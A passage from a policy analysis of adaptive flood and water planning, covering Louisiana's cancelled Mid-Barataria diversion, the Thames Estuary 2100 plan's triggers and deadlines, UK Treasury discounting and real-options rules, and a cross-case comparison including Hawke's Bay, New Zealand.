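### Adaptation or reversal

Adaptive planning is meant to let planners change course, so a cancellation can be a sign that it is working. New evidence had reduced the project's expected benefit, costs had risen, and the state stopped before spending another $2.4 billion. On this view, the $618.5 million already spent was the cost of learning that the project should be stopped.

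The order of events counts against this reading. Landry's December 2024 letter detailed the objections on cost, lawsuits, permits, fishing and salt water, but mentioned "science conflicts" without specifying them. The FTN figures appeared in the March 2025 letter, after the administration had spent a year reviewing the project. CPRA's termination notice did not list land gain among its reasons. The project's monitoring plan had triggers, but they were for managing the diversion once it was running, and the notice cited none of them.

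However, the diversion was not tested well enough to call it a robust choice that politicians overturned. The 2017 plan relied on a single environmental scenario. By the time CPRA began using two, it was already treating Mid-Barataria as part of the future coast, so it never tested the diversion against both. It did test the other projects in the 2023 plan that way, but on a simulated coast that included the diversion, which will no longer be built.

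The evidence so far suggests that Louisiana cancelled the Mid-Barataria diversion for political reasons, and that nobody had shown the project to be a robust choice. A CPRA document from before April 2025 that compared Mid-Barataria with its replacement, Myrtle Grove and dredging, using FTN's flows and current costs, would be a good reason to reconsider this conclusion. So would a similar technical case against Mid-Breton. Without one, a general policy against large diversions would explain both cancellations. CPRA could also run the comparison now, for the 2029 plan. If Mid-Barataria performed worse than its replacement in both scenarios, cancelling it would have been the right decision, whatever the state's reasons at the time.

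## How Thames Estuary 2100 ties flood defences to observed sea level

Unlike Louisiana's master plan, Thames Estuary 2100 relies on triggers. The Environment Agency fixed the heights the flood walls must reach at each stage, and it moves the dates as it revises its assessment of sea level rise. The government approved the plan in 2012, so there are now 14 years of results to judge.

### What the plan protects

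In 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed 307 people in England, 59 of them on Canvey Island in the Thames Estuary, according to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*. The death toll across four countries was more than 2,500, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *As the Thames Barrier reaches 40 officials say it will need adaptations*.

The disaster led to the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates across the river at Woolwich in east London. Construction began in 1974, and the Barrier came into use in 1982. It cost £535 million, or about £2.6 billion in today's money, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026). *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper on the later plan, notes that the Barrier and improvements to nearby walls took 30 years to plan and build.

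Operators normally leave the Thames Barrier's gates open so that ships and ordinary tides can pass, and close them against the higher tides that storms produce. Upstream, walls and embankments hold back everyday high tides. The walls downstream have to hold back storm tides as well, because the Barrier does not protect them. Together the defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

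### Why the planners rejected a single design for 2100

When planning began, nobody knew how high the water would get. *Assessing the effect of climate change on the flood risk to London*, a case study for the UK's assessment of university research (REF), describes an early estimate by the climate scientists Lowe and Gregory. They calculated that, with high emissions, a once-in-50-years flood on the south-east coast would be about 1.2 metres higher by 2100. Stormier weather accounted for 70 centimetres of that, so more than half of the increase depended on a forecast of future winds. The rising sea accounted for about 33 centimetres and sinking land for the rest.

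The planners' worst case was much higher, with extreme water levels rising by 4.2 metres by 2100. They lowered it to 2.7 metres after later modelling suggested that climate change would affect storm surges much less than they had assumed. A barrier designed for the original worst case would have been 1.5 metres higher than the revised one required, but one designed for a mild rise might have become too low within a few decades.

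Projections of sea-level rise still vary widely. The agency now plans for average sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, to rise by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, the highest of the UK's official 2018 projections. A Met Office and University of Bristol study projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). The study's worst case, in which ice sheets become unstable, is a rise of more than 15 metres by 2300.

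The Environment Agency therefore raises defences in stages. It expects London to need a barrier with two sets of gates, and locks for ships, by 2120. It could build one much sooner, but current projections do not justify the extra cost, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Such a barrier would also do more damage to wildlife, water quality and shipping.

### Working back from the threshold

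Planners first identify the point at which each defence no longer gives the required protection. The Barrier and the walls downstream must protect against a storm tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. As the sea rises, that storm tide gets higher, until the defences no longer meet this standard.

Upstream, the threshold is how many times a year operators have to close the Barrier. The agency has set the limit at an average of 50 closures, or about one in 14 of the river's roughly 700 high tides a year. Operators could keep London dry for a while by closing the Barrier more often, but each closure adds wear, blocks shipping and leaves less time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream let them leave the gates open for more high tides.

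The planners then list the measures in order of how much sea-level rise they can handle. On the Thames, the list runs from higher walls, through an upgraded or new barrier, to a barrier with two sets of gates that closes on many ordinary tides. The last resort is a barrage, which would shut out the tide permanently. The planners link these measures into pathways, checking that each step does not rule out the next. For example, engineers could later add a second set of gates and locks to a new barrier at Long Reach, downstream of the present one.

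Finally, the planners work back from each threshold to the date by which someone has to decide:

$$t_{\text{decide}} = t^{*} - L, \qquad \text{where } S(t^{*}) = S^{*}$$

Here S(t) is the projected water level in year t, S* is the level at which the defence stops giving the required protection, t* is the year the water is projected to reach that level, and L is the lead time. The agency expects the Barrier to reach its threshold in 2070. With a lead time of 30 years, the decision on its successor is due by 2040.

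The table shows one pathway, which leads to a new barrier at Long Reach. The dates are deadlines for finishing each step.

| Step | Height added | Date in the 2012 plan | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream | 30–60 cm in some places | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the Barrier's successor | – | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream | about 50 cm in some places | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the new barrier working | – | 2070 | 2070 |
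| Raise walls downstream again | a further 100–150 cm | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise walls upstream again | a further 50 cm in some places | 2100 | 2090 |

The defence heights stay the same however fast the sea rises, but the dates depend heavily on that rate. The agency expects the first 50-centimetre increase upstream to last from 2050 to 2090, which implies a rise in sea level of about 12.5 millimetres a year. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the average rate at Southend between 1990 and 2018, the same increase would last about 139 years.

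### What the agency monitors

The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls, use of the Barrier and the number of people at risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten.

Sea level is the most important of these signposts, but short-term changes in it are hard to interpret. In the five-year review, written in 2016 and also published under the title *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency found that sea level rose by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. The ten-year review's figure of 3.6 millimetres a year covers a longer period, so it doesn't mean that the rise had slowed. The average since 1911 was only 1.4 millimetres a year, which is good evidence of acceleration. The last four years had the highest average sea levels around the UK since 1901, according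 to the National Oceanography Centre (2026).

Barrier closures are a much poorer signpost. Operators closed the Thames Barrier 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but they closed it more than five times in only eight of the 38 years to mid-2020. They closed it 75 times in the 2000s and 74 times in the 2010s, and the ten-year review found no statistically significant increase in closures. The IET counted 221 closures by May 2024. Subtracting those from earlier decades leaves about 33 since the start of 2020, or seven to eight a year, about the same rate as in the 2000s and 2010s.

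The agency still expects closures to increase quickly, with good reason. Many tides now peak a little below the level at which the gates close, so a modest rise in sea level would push a lot of them over it. If the agency waited for closures to increase before acting, it would probably have too little time left to raise the walls.

The plan therefore sets its deadlines by projected sea level and uses measurements to check the projections, so it responds less automatically to observed sea level than the word "trigger" suggests.

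### What the 2023 update changed

The first full update, in April 2023, moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, even though the ten-year review had found that the recent rate of sea level rise was similar to the original projection.

The review had identified two other reasons for an earlier date. The agency was adopting a higher sea-level projection, and it had revised its estimate of how high ordinary spring tides (the largest of the regular tides) already were.

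Downstream, the same higher projection called for an earlier deadline, but the agency had also found that its starting estimate for storm tides was too high, and correcting it called for a later one. The two changes offset each other, so the deadline stayed at 2040. A planner who tracked only the rate of sea-level rise would have missed the correction, and an error in the estimate of today's water level can move a deadline by years.

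The agency moved the decision on the Barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040 for a different reason. It still wanted the successor working by 2070, but it now allowed 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. The original Barrier and its associated works had taken 30 years, so the estimate in the first version of the plan was optimistic, and the agency could have checked it against that record. Downstream, the agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan higher walls from five years to between 10 and 15.

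The update also reopened the choice of successor to the Barrier. In 2012 the agency had favoured either upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, so the agency kept all seven open. Four of them are almost level with one another on costs and benefits. One of those four would let storm water spread over marshes downstream, but it would need more reliable flood forecasts than the agency has now.

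### What the agency has delivered

The first large programme of works finished in March 2025. The Environment Agency reports in *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme* that the work cost over £450 million and gave better protection to more than 34,000 homes. Contractors repaired walls and embankments, some of them over 100 years old, and replaced worn parts of the Barrier's gates. This is a solid record of maintenance, but any competent flood agency would have needed to repair old walls, with or without adaptive pathways.

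The reviews have continued, a little behind schedule. The Environment Agency had promised the updated plan for 2022 and published it in 2023. It planned the next monitoring review for 2025 and published a summary on 6 August 2026, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Delays of about a year matter little in a plan that runs to 2100, and many long-term plans never get a second review.

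The condition of the fixed defences is more worrying. In the ten-year review, 97.5 per cent of them met their target condition, down from 98.6 per cent five years earlier and just below the agency's goal of 98 per cent. There are over 3,000 of these defences, so about 75 fell short, compared with about 42 before. The agency warned that the network might be deteriorating faster than it had expected.

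The Environment Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's defences (39 per cent by length), and landowners and other organisations are responsible for the rest. In London, an 1879 law lets the agency do the work itself if an owner refuses, and charge the owner for it. Outside London, the agency has no express power to force owners to maintain their defences. Even when a trigger shows that a wall must be higher, the agency may need someone else to agree to raise it.

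Work to secure land for a new barrier is at an early stage. In December 2025 the agency published maps of two areas where it might be built, covering 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach. The agency wants the land ready by 2050. Until it chooses an option, it will need rights to the land for all of them, in a part of England where developers also want to build. Paying for those rights buys a real option, meaning the ability to choose later, and the Treasury's spending rules affect whether the agency can justify the cost.

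Operators also close the Barrier when rain has swollen the Thames, which keeps the tide out and leaves more room for river water. This protects parts of west London, but it uses up some of the Barrier's limited closures, so the agency plans to phase it out by 2035. This is the first step that clearly makes some people worse off, because flood risk in those areas will rise. The agency accepts this and has promised to work with residents on other measures.

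### The Barrier may not last until 2070

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to The Greenwich Wire, the officials' reason was that operators were using the gates more often than expected. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. The agency has not changed its published date. Caroline Douglass, its director for flood risk, said it was assessing options including upgrading or replacing the Barrier.

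Applying the plan's own method to the new dates gives an uncomfortable result. If the steps before opening take as long as the agency now assumes, the timetable would look like this:

| Step | Published plan | Barrier needed by 2060 | Barrier needed by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an option | 2040 | 2030 | 2020 |
| Have the land ready | 2050 | 2040 | 2030 |
| Have the successor working | 2070 | 2060 | 2050 |

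If the officials' earlier date is right, the deadline for deciding passed six years ago. The agency could try to shorten the lead time, but the history of the original Barrier gives little reason to expect that it would succeed.

The report also said that closures were expected to reach 50 a year by 2035. That is more than six times the average rate up to 2024, and the counts published for that period show no sign of the increase. But if the forecast is right, closures will reach the threshold for raising the upstream walls 15 years before the current deadline of 2050.

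The agency has other ways to reduce closures. Ivan Haigh, an oceanographer quoted by e-mc2.gr, thinks the Barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if operators kept closing it for river floods. He is fairly confident that it could last until 2050 or 2060 if they stopped doing so, forecast tides more accurately and eventually had higher walls upstream. Better forecasts would help because operators now close the gates for some tides that turn out to be harmless. Even with all three changes, his estimate is at least ten years earlier than the official date.

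Higher walls may be the hardest of the three to achieve. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some people inside the agency doubt it can raise the upstream defences as planned, because so many landowners would have to take part. Rosanes also reports that nobody has settled how to pay for a new barrier. Earlier public estimates for one were £6 billion to £9 billion. A £20 billion barrier would cost more than the agency's published estimate of £16.2 billion for all the work on the estuary to 2100.

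### Whether keeping the options open has worked

No trigger has yet forced the agency to make a very expensive decision. The £450 million programme was spent on maintaining existing defences and comes to less than 3 per cent of the estimated cost to 2100. Critics can reasonably say that the plan has been easy to follow so far because it left the difficult choices for decades later. Bringing a deadline forward from 2065 to 2050 required very little spending in 2023, but raising the walls will be expensive, and telling riverside landowners that they have to help will be difficult.

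The best reply is that the plan was meant to keep choices open, and that the agency has already learned useful things by waiting. The worst-case estimate for 2100 fell by 1.5 metres while the plan was being prepared. The two options that looked best in 2012 no longer stand out, so committing early to either might have been a mistake. Meanwhile, London has stayed protected without paying for a new barrier.

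This is a good defence of the decision not to build in 2012. It doesn't show that the agency will be able to build when it needs to, and waiting has value only if it can. Most of the errors found so far increase the risk of building too late. The agency underestimated how long it would take to plan walls and replace the Barrier, and it may have overestimated how long the Barrier will last. Sea level, the plan's central uncertainty, has so far risen roughly as projected.

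There is therefore more evidence that the reviews work than that the triggers do. The agency rechecked its assumptions, found serious mistakes and published earlier deadlines, which a fixed plan would have given it less reason to do. Ministers have not yet had to decide whether to spend £20 billion because a threshold is approaching. The agency has promised to reassess all the options by 2030. If the Barrier needs replacing by 2060, the agency must also choose an option by 2030.

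## How UK Treasury rules made room for paying for flexibility

The Environment Agency has to show that money will be well spent before it buys land for a new Thames barrier or gives a flood wall wider foundations than today's sea requires. It isn't enough that its engineers think the choice could be useful in 2070. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, explains how to make the case. Departments and their agencies must follow it for any significant proposal, according to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the web page that carries the current edition.

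A real option can easily fail an appraisal, because its cost comes now and its benefit decades later, if at all. Whether a flexible design passes depends on the discount rate and on how officials treat the future.

### How officials add up costs and benefits

Officials estimate the costs and benefits of each option year by year, in money where they can, and remove the effect of inflation. They then discount the results, which means counting a pound in the future as worth less than a pound today. With a constant discount rate r, and with benefits B and costs C in year t, the present values are

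$$PV_B = \sum_t \frac{B_t}{(1+r)^t}, \qquad PV_C = \sum_t \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

The net present social value is the first minus the second, and the benefit-cost ratio is the first divided by the second.

In February 2026, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* set the discount rate at 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. At 3.5 per cent, £1,000 of flood damage avoided in 30 years' time is worth £356 today. Part of the reason for discounting is that people will probably be richer by then, so an extra pound will matter less to them. A year of life doesn't lose value as incomes grow, so the Treasury leaves that part out for effects on health and life and discounts them at 1.5 per cent.

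The standard appraisal period for infrastructure is 60 years. An appraisal of buying land in 2026 for a barrier that opens in 2070 would therefore count only 16 years of the barrier's service. Officials can use a longer period for measures that reduce climate risks, but only if the Treasury agrees.

### What a single expected future leaves out

The UK government's *Accounting for the effects of climate change*, a supplement to the Green Book revised in April 2025, gives a simple example of a real option. Climate change is equally likely to have a high or a low impact on a river. A standard flood wall costs 100 and prevents 170 of damage if the impact is high, but none if it is low. The alternative is to spend 60 on the groundworks for an upgradeable wall and decide later, when the impact is clearer, whether to spend another 50 on the upgrade.

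An official who works with one expected future would use the average benefit, which is 85 for either wall. The standard wall then loses 15. The upgradeable wall costs 110 including its upgrade, so it loses 25 and looks like the worse choice.

But nobody would pay for the upgrade if the impact turned out to be low. Counting its cost only in the future where the impact is high lowers the average cost to 85, which removes the loss. The improvement of 25 is the value of the option, because there is a 50 per cent chance of saving 50.

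The guidance mistakenly values the upgradeable wall at plus 5. It uses a payoff of 70 for both walls when the impact is high, but on the stated costs the upgradeable wall's payoff should be 60 (170 minus 60 minus 50). With the correct payoff, the upgradeable wall still beats the standard one, and would do so until the chance of a high impact passed 80 per cent. However, it is worth no more than building nothing, so the example doesn't quite justify the investment as intended.

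### How much depends on the discount rate

That example ignores discounting, which matters a great deal when the saving is decades away. Suppose a council is choosing between two invented walls. A plain wall costs 60, and if the sea rises fast the council must replace it for 100 in 30 years. A wall with wide foundations costs 70, and the council can raise it for 40 instead. If the sea rises slowly, either wall will do as it is. With p as the chance of a fast rise, the average costs are

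$$\text{Plain} = 60 + \frac{100\,p}{(1+r)^{30}}, \qquad \text{Wide} = 70 + \frac{40\,p}{(1+r)^{30}}$$

The wide foundations cost 10 more now and save 60 in year 30 if the sea rises fast. They are cheaper on average when

$$p > \frac{10\,(1+r)^{30}}{60}$$

At 3.5 per cent, the multiplier is 1.035 to the power of 30, or 2.81, so p must exceed 28.1/60, or about 47 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, the multiplier is 1.56 and the threshold falls to 15.6/60, or about 26 per cent.

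| Discount rate | Where the rate comes from | Value today of saving 60 in year 30 | Chance of fast rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Treasury rate before 2003 | 10.4 | 96% |
| 3.5% | Treasury rate from 2003 | 21.4 | 47% |
| 3% | Treasury rate from October 2026 | 24.7 | 40% |
| 1.5% | Rate for health and life in February 2026 | 38.4 | 26% |

An official who considered only the most likely future would buy the plain wall whenever a fast rise was less than 50 per cent likely. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, a calculation that weighs both futures gives a different answer only if the chance of a fast rise is between 47 and 50 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, that range widens to between 26 and 50 per cent. In this example, teaching officials to value options would therefore have changed few decisions until the discount rate fell.

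The largest fall in the table dates from 2003, when HM Treasury's *The Green Book* cut the discount rate from 6 per cent to 3.5. The two rates aren't quite comparable. The Treasury explained that officials had in practice also used the 6 per cent rate to allow for other things, including optimism, which the 2003 edition corrected for separately. Still, a council following the old rule would have needed to be nearly certain of a fast rise before paying for wide foundations.

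The next big change came 23 years later. The University of York (2026) reported that the government cut the headline discount rate to 3 per cent in the October 2026 Budget and promised to review it every five years. The cut followed an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom's (2026) *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. Ministers accepted 15 of its 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

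A lower discount rate helps only some kinds of flexibility, though. It favours wide foundations because the council spends more now to spend less later. But the Thames plan has so far saved money mostly by waiting, which becomes less valuable as the rate falls. Delaying a £20 billion barrier by a year is worth about £680 million at 3.5 per cent but £580 million at 3 per cent, measured in the year the bill was originally due.

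Securing land for the barrier is more like the wide foundations. If a 3 per cent discount rate applied throughout, each pound spent in 2026 would have to save £3.67 in 2070. The agency is considering two areas, and if each had an even chance of being used, a pound spent on either would have to save £7.34 if that area were chosen. But land prices have tended to rise faster than inflation, and the Treasury lets officials count this where it makes a significant difference.

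### Which came first, the Thames plan or the guidance

The Environment Agency set up the Thames project in 2002, a year before the Treasury cut the discount rate to 3.5 per cent, and spent six years studying the estuary, according to weADAPT's *Accounting for the Effects of Climate Change*. The planners described their approach in July 2008 at a flood conference held by Defra, the environment department. Their paper, *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, traces the treatment of uncertainty to 2003 guidance from the UK Climate Impacts Programme and to ESPACE, a European planning project.

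The Environment Agency put its draft plan out for comment in the *TE2100 Plan Consultation Document*, dated April 2009. The Treasury and Defra issued the first version of their climate supplement in June 2009, according to the date in PIK's *Real options analysis*. *Incorporating real options into flood risk management decision making* points out that this version proposed real options as a suitable way to assess adaptation.

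The Thames approach came first, and Defra had heard about it a year before the guidance appeared. The planners probably influenced the guidance, but the dates don't prove that they did. The officials who wrote the later guidance could have started from the same 2003 guidance, and economists had been applying real options to business investment since at least 1994. A drafting note or acknowledgement naming the Thames team would be much better evidence.

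Some influence also ran in the other direction. The weADAPT case study of the Thames plan reuses the title of the government's guidance and adds a "theoretical consideration" of real option analysis. The wording suggests that the team designed and chose the plan by other means and examined the technique alongside it.

Defra added an annex on real options to its 2010 economics paper, *Adapting to Climate Change*. The government revised the climate supplement in 2020 and again in 2025. The 2025 version presents the Thames plan as a case study in adaptive pathways, so an official proposing something similar can now cite the government's own guidance as a precedent.

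### How the Thames plan was justified

The Thames planners compared four packages of measures. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* says the planners took an adaptive approach because future extreme water levels were uncertain and the decisions would be long-lived, expensive and hard to reverse. The Treasury considers real options most useful under these same conditions.

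Contractors later updated the economic case. JBA Consulting's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* reports that the plan remained economically viable and its preferred option still valid. This supports the preferred option less than it seems to, because the agency still had all seven options for the Barrier open in 2023.

JBA also ranked options by net present social value before the agency had widely adopted that measure. Ranking by net value rather than benefit-cost ratio can change the order. In an invented example, a repair that costs 10 and brings benefits of 40 has a ratio of 4 and a net value of 30. A new barrier that costs 100 and brings benefits of 250 has a ratio of 2.5 and a net value of 150. Ranking by ratio puts the repair first, which could be a mistake if the agency can afford the barrier and has to choose between them.

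We can learn little about the plan's benefit-cost ratio from its published totals. The benefit of a flood wall is the damage it is expected to prevent each year, discounted, and no single flood would destroy every home in the estuary. The Treasury therefore wouldn't recognise as a benefit-cost ratio the figure of about 20 obtained by dividing the £321 billion of homes protected by the £16.2 billion cost.

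We would learn little about flexibility even from a correct ratio for the whole plan, because almost any competent way of defending London would look good compared with letting its walls crumble. Comparing a flexible plan with a rigid one is harder. As with the choice of foundations, the result depends on how much extra the flexibility costs, how much it could save, and how likely anyone is to use it.

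Passing the appraisal doesn't secure funding either. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* acknowledges a gap between government funds and projected costs. The agency promised a strategy by 2025 for closing the gap, with help from long-term loans, green finance or those who benefit from the defences.

### Where the probabilities come from

It is odd to use real options to justify a plan designed for deep uncertainty, because every calculation of option value so far has needed a probability. In the February 2026 edition of its guidance, the Treasury recommends real options for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, but warns that estimating the probabilities can introduce "spurious accuracy".

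One response is to calculate a switching value, the Treasury's term for a break-even point like the one for the invented town's large plan. The Treasury now requires them for at least the preferred option. At the current discount rate, the wide foundations break even if the chance of fast sea-level rise is 40 per cent.

In another of the climate supplement's examples, a new public building without extra flood defences is worth 300 if the world warms by 2°C but only 100 if it warms by 4°C. With the defences, it is worth 250 either way. The government leaves the choice to the decision-maker's appetite for risk, but the figures also give a switching value, because the defences are worth having if the chance of the hotter future is above 25 per cent. A planner who preferred to minimise the largest regret would add them without needing to estimate that chance, because adding them could waste at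 most 50, while leaving them out could cost 150.

Planners can also repeat the appraisal with several sets of probabilities. For example, three groups of experts might put the chance of a fast rise at 20, 45 and 70 per cent.

| Chance of fast rise | Average gain from wide foundations at 3.5% | Average gain at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5.7 | −5.1 |
| 45% | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| 70% | +5.0 | +7.3 |

The first and third groups disagree at either rate, and more calculation won't reconcile them. The second group, with no new information about the sea, would have rejected the wide foundations in September 2026 and accepted them in November.

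A switching value for one number also assumes that all the others are right. If a fast rise required a new wall after 20 years instead of 30, the switching value at a 3 per cent discount rate would drop from 40 to 30 per cent. If instead there were a one-in-five chance that the council would miss the moment to raise the wall on the foundations it had paid for, and have to replace it anyway, the switching value would rise from 40 to 51 per cent. The UK government accepts that flexible plans depend on someone monitoring the climate and noticing when it crosses a threshold. On the Thames, they also depend on ministers and landowners agreeing to pay.

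Robust decision making does not require agreed probabilities, but the climate supplement treats it as an advanced technique. The supplement suggests that officials consider it where the effort would be proportionate, and refers them to an outside report for advice on such methods. For most long-lived projects, the Treasury asks for at least two climate scenarios, one with 2°C of warming and one with 4°C. This minimum is no more than Louisiana used in 2023. The rules have therefore done more to allow spending on flexibility than to encourage the methods that would show which kinds are worth the money.

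The 2025 review of the Green Book may help in a different way. Officials must no longer reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a fixed level, such as two. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* (2026) says that decisions now take account of the full range of effects instead of a single measure. This gives a flexible design a better chance when much of its value is hard to express in pounds, but it also gives ministers more discretion to prefer something else.

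### How often projects use the rules

National policy encouraged flood planners to adapt in stages. The best evidence on whether they did is the Environment Agency's *Accounting for adaptive capacity in FCERM options appraisal*, a research report on flood and coastal schemes, which found that such approaches were "not being adopted extensively". Planners still tended to take precautionary approaches, which usually means building for a high estimate from the start. The report lists the lack of clear methods for valuing adaptive approaches as one obstacle.

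The agency commissioned a guide to fill the gap. *Practical Techniques for Valuing Adaptive Capacity in FCERM Options Appraisal* uses decision trees to calculate the benefits of adapting later, within the Treasury's existing rules for cost-benefit analysis, and works through a case study. The guide makes the technique easier to use, but analysts still need probabilities for the branches of the tree.

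The agency's finding is a general judgement, not a count of schemes, but the agency is well placed to judge because it oversees much of the country's flood defence. Low use could also be partly sensible. If the wide foundations cost 20 extra instead of 10, they would be worth building only if a fast rise were more than 81 per cent likely, and many councils would be right to refuse them. A stronger test would be to use a decision tree to appraise flexible versions of a sample of approved schemes and count how many planners had passed over a better design.

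Training in real options is still patchy. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, a set of worked examples to accompany the 2026 edition, has chapters on discounting, sensitivity analysis and switching values, but none on real options. The climate supplement does include a worked example of a real option, but the calculation is wrong.

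## What conditions let the analysis change decisions

The UK government has recommended real options analysis to its flood planners since 2009, but few use it. Evidently a government recommendation is not enough to get an analysis into a decision. Nine conditions recur in the histories of the Colorado, the Louisiana coast and the Thames as reasons why analysis did or didn't influence decisions. The table gives a rough judgement on each condition, based on the sections on those three places.

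| Condition | Colorado River | Louisiana coast | Thames Estuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to plan and power to act | Mostly: the Department runs the dams but can't rewrite water rights | Mostly: CPRA must write the plan and carry it out, but needs permits from others | Partly: the agency can't make owners outside London maintain their walls |
| Money tied to the plan | No: the 2012 study priced its portfolios without funding them | Partly: spill settlements pay for some of a $50 billion list | Partly: £450 million went on repairs, but a new barrier has no funding |
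| Deadline or revision cycle | Yes: the 2007 rules were about to expire | Yes: the law requires a new plan every six years | Yes: the agency updates the plan every ten years |
| Model that rivals accept | Mostly: states paid for work with it and tribes asked for more | Partly: two models disagreed about Mid-Barataria | Untested: no very expensive choice has depended on one |
| Spending rules that credit flexibility | Little bearing: the dispute was over water | No: the Planning Tool counts land gained and damage avoided | Yes: Treasury guidance allows for real options |
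| Indicators measurable in time | Yes: lake levels and river flow | Partly: CPRA can measure land and sea level, but has no triggers | Partly: sea level is usable, but Barrier closures increase too late |
| Trained staff inside the agency | Yes by 2026: the Bureau led the analysis | Partly: RAND built the Planning Tool | Yes: the agency runs its own reviews |
| Recent disaster | A slow one: the emptiest reservoirs since 1963 | Yes: Hurricane Katrina | No: the great flood was in 1953 |
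| Few parties able to block | No: seven states, any of which can sue | No: a parish, the Corps and a new governor all held up the diversion | No: others are responsible for 88 per cent of the defences |

### What three cases can rule out

Three cases are too few to prove that any condition is necessary. Nine conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 512 ways, and the table covers three of them. But one counterexample is enough to rule out a condition as necessary, and four of the nine are easily ruled out if the test is whether the analysis shaped an adopted plan.

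The Thames project in London needed neither a recent disaster nor the government's guidance on real options. The Environment Agency set it up 49 years after the 1953 flood and published its draft plan two months before the government issued the guidance. The Department of the Interior adopted new rules for the Colorado without a construction budget. All three places adopted plans even though many parties could block parts of them.

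Money and consent matter more at the next stage, when projects have to be built. Louisiana had a legal mandate, billions of dollars in settlement money and years of modelling behind the Mid-Barataria diversion, and still cancelled it. Even if a long list of projects wins a unanimous vote, neighbours who expect to lose from one of them may be able to stop it.

The Colorado shows that a shared model can do little without an agreement on how to share the losses. States and tribes wanted results from the Bureau's model, but the states still couldn't agree on who should take the cuts. A good model may even make such a dispute worse, because each party can see from the results what it stands to lose.

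### The Colorado compared with itself

The best evidence on deadlines comes from comparing the Bureau's 2012 and 2026 studies, which examined the same river with the same family of methods and the same planning model, CRSS. There is no documented sign that the first study influenced the agreements made in the following seven years, while the second supplied the alternatives and tests behind a signed decision.

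The Department had to replace expiring rules in 2026, whereas nobody had to decide anything in 2012. This is a good reason to think that analysis is more likely to change decisions when a decision is unavoidable. But the lakes were also much emptier in 2026, so the deadline can't explain the whole difference.

The Bureau of Reclamation's staff also had more practice than in 2012, when they relied on RAND's help. The Bureau says its team for the 2026 draft wrote its own version of the scenario-discovery algorithm so that it could check all 1,200 futures. It calls the draft the first use of DMDU for a decision covering many resources across the whole basin, and acknowledges "growing pains."

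The remaining possible condition is an agency with a duty to plan and at least some power to act. All three places have one, so we can't tell from them what happens without it.

### New Zealand has the guidance but not the payer

The New Zealand government has recommended adaptive pathways to coastal councils since 2017. The Ministry for the Environment's *Coastal hazards and climate change guidance* (2024) covers how to set triggers, fund the work and monitor the coast, and has an appendix on barriers to uptake. These councils have had more official encouragement to plan flexibly than the Thames planners had when they started.

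Three councils in Hawke's Bay began a joint strategy in late 2014. In Napier, the main city on that coast, nearly 8,000 homes stand less than 1.5 metres above the high-water mark of spring tides. Consultants assessed the hazards along 16 stretches of shore over a 100-year horizon. Two community panels then compared options in eleven workshops, partly using real options analysis, and a joint committee endorsed their recommendations in February 2018.

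Two years later the work was at risk of stalling, according to the Ministry for the Environment and Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120* (2020). The councils could not agree which of them was responsible. Under New Zealand law, regional councils must control land use to avoid or reduce natural hazards, and city and district councils must control the effects of land use for the same purpose. So it was unclear which council should tax residents for the part of the work that benefits everyone, or how much extra to charge the owners of protected homes.

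A 2016 estimate put the total cost at NZ$130 million to NZ$285 million. Spread evenly over 100 years, that is NZ$1.3 million to NZ$2.85 million a year, though actual spending would vary much more from year to year. The councils also worried that however they split the cost might become the model for the whole country.

The joint committee passed the strategy to the regional council in August 2024, after nearly a decade of work (Hawke's Bay Regional Council, *Coastal Hazards Joint Committee hands over Strategy development to Regional Council*, 2024). In late 2025 the council was still asking residents what they thought, and its deputy chair said that views differed on how to share the costs (Scoop, *Communities Have Told Regional Council What Matters Most In Response To Coastal*). The council hopes to put the strategy into its 2027 long-term plan (Hawke's Bay Regional Council, *Coastal Hazards*),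 nine years after the committee's endorsement.

Hawke's Bay had a revision cycle because New Zealand councils renew their long-term plans every three years, but a council can renew its plan and leave out the difficult item. The Department of the Interior did not have that choice on the Colorado, because the old rules would lapse whether it acted or not. An expiry date therefore seems much more effective at forcing a decision than a schedule of reviews. In this respect, the Thames looks more like Hawke's Bay than the Colorado.

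Hawke's Bay is the best evidence that a responsible body matters, because it had most of the other conditions. But residents may not want to pay, in which case clearer duties would only have brought the refusal sooner.

### Studies that councils shelved or rejected

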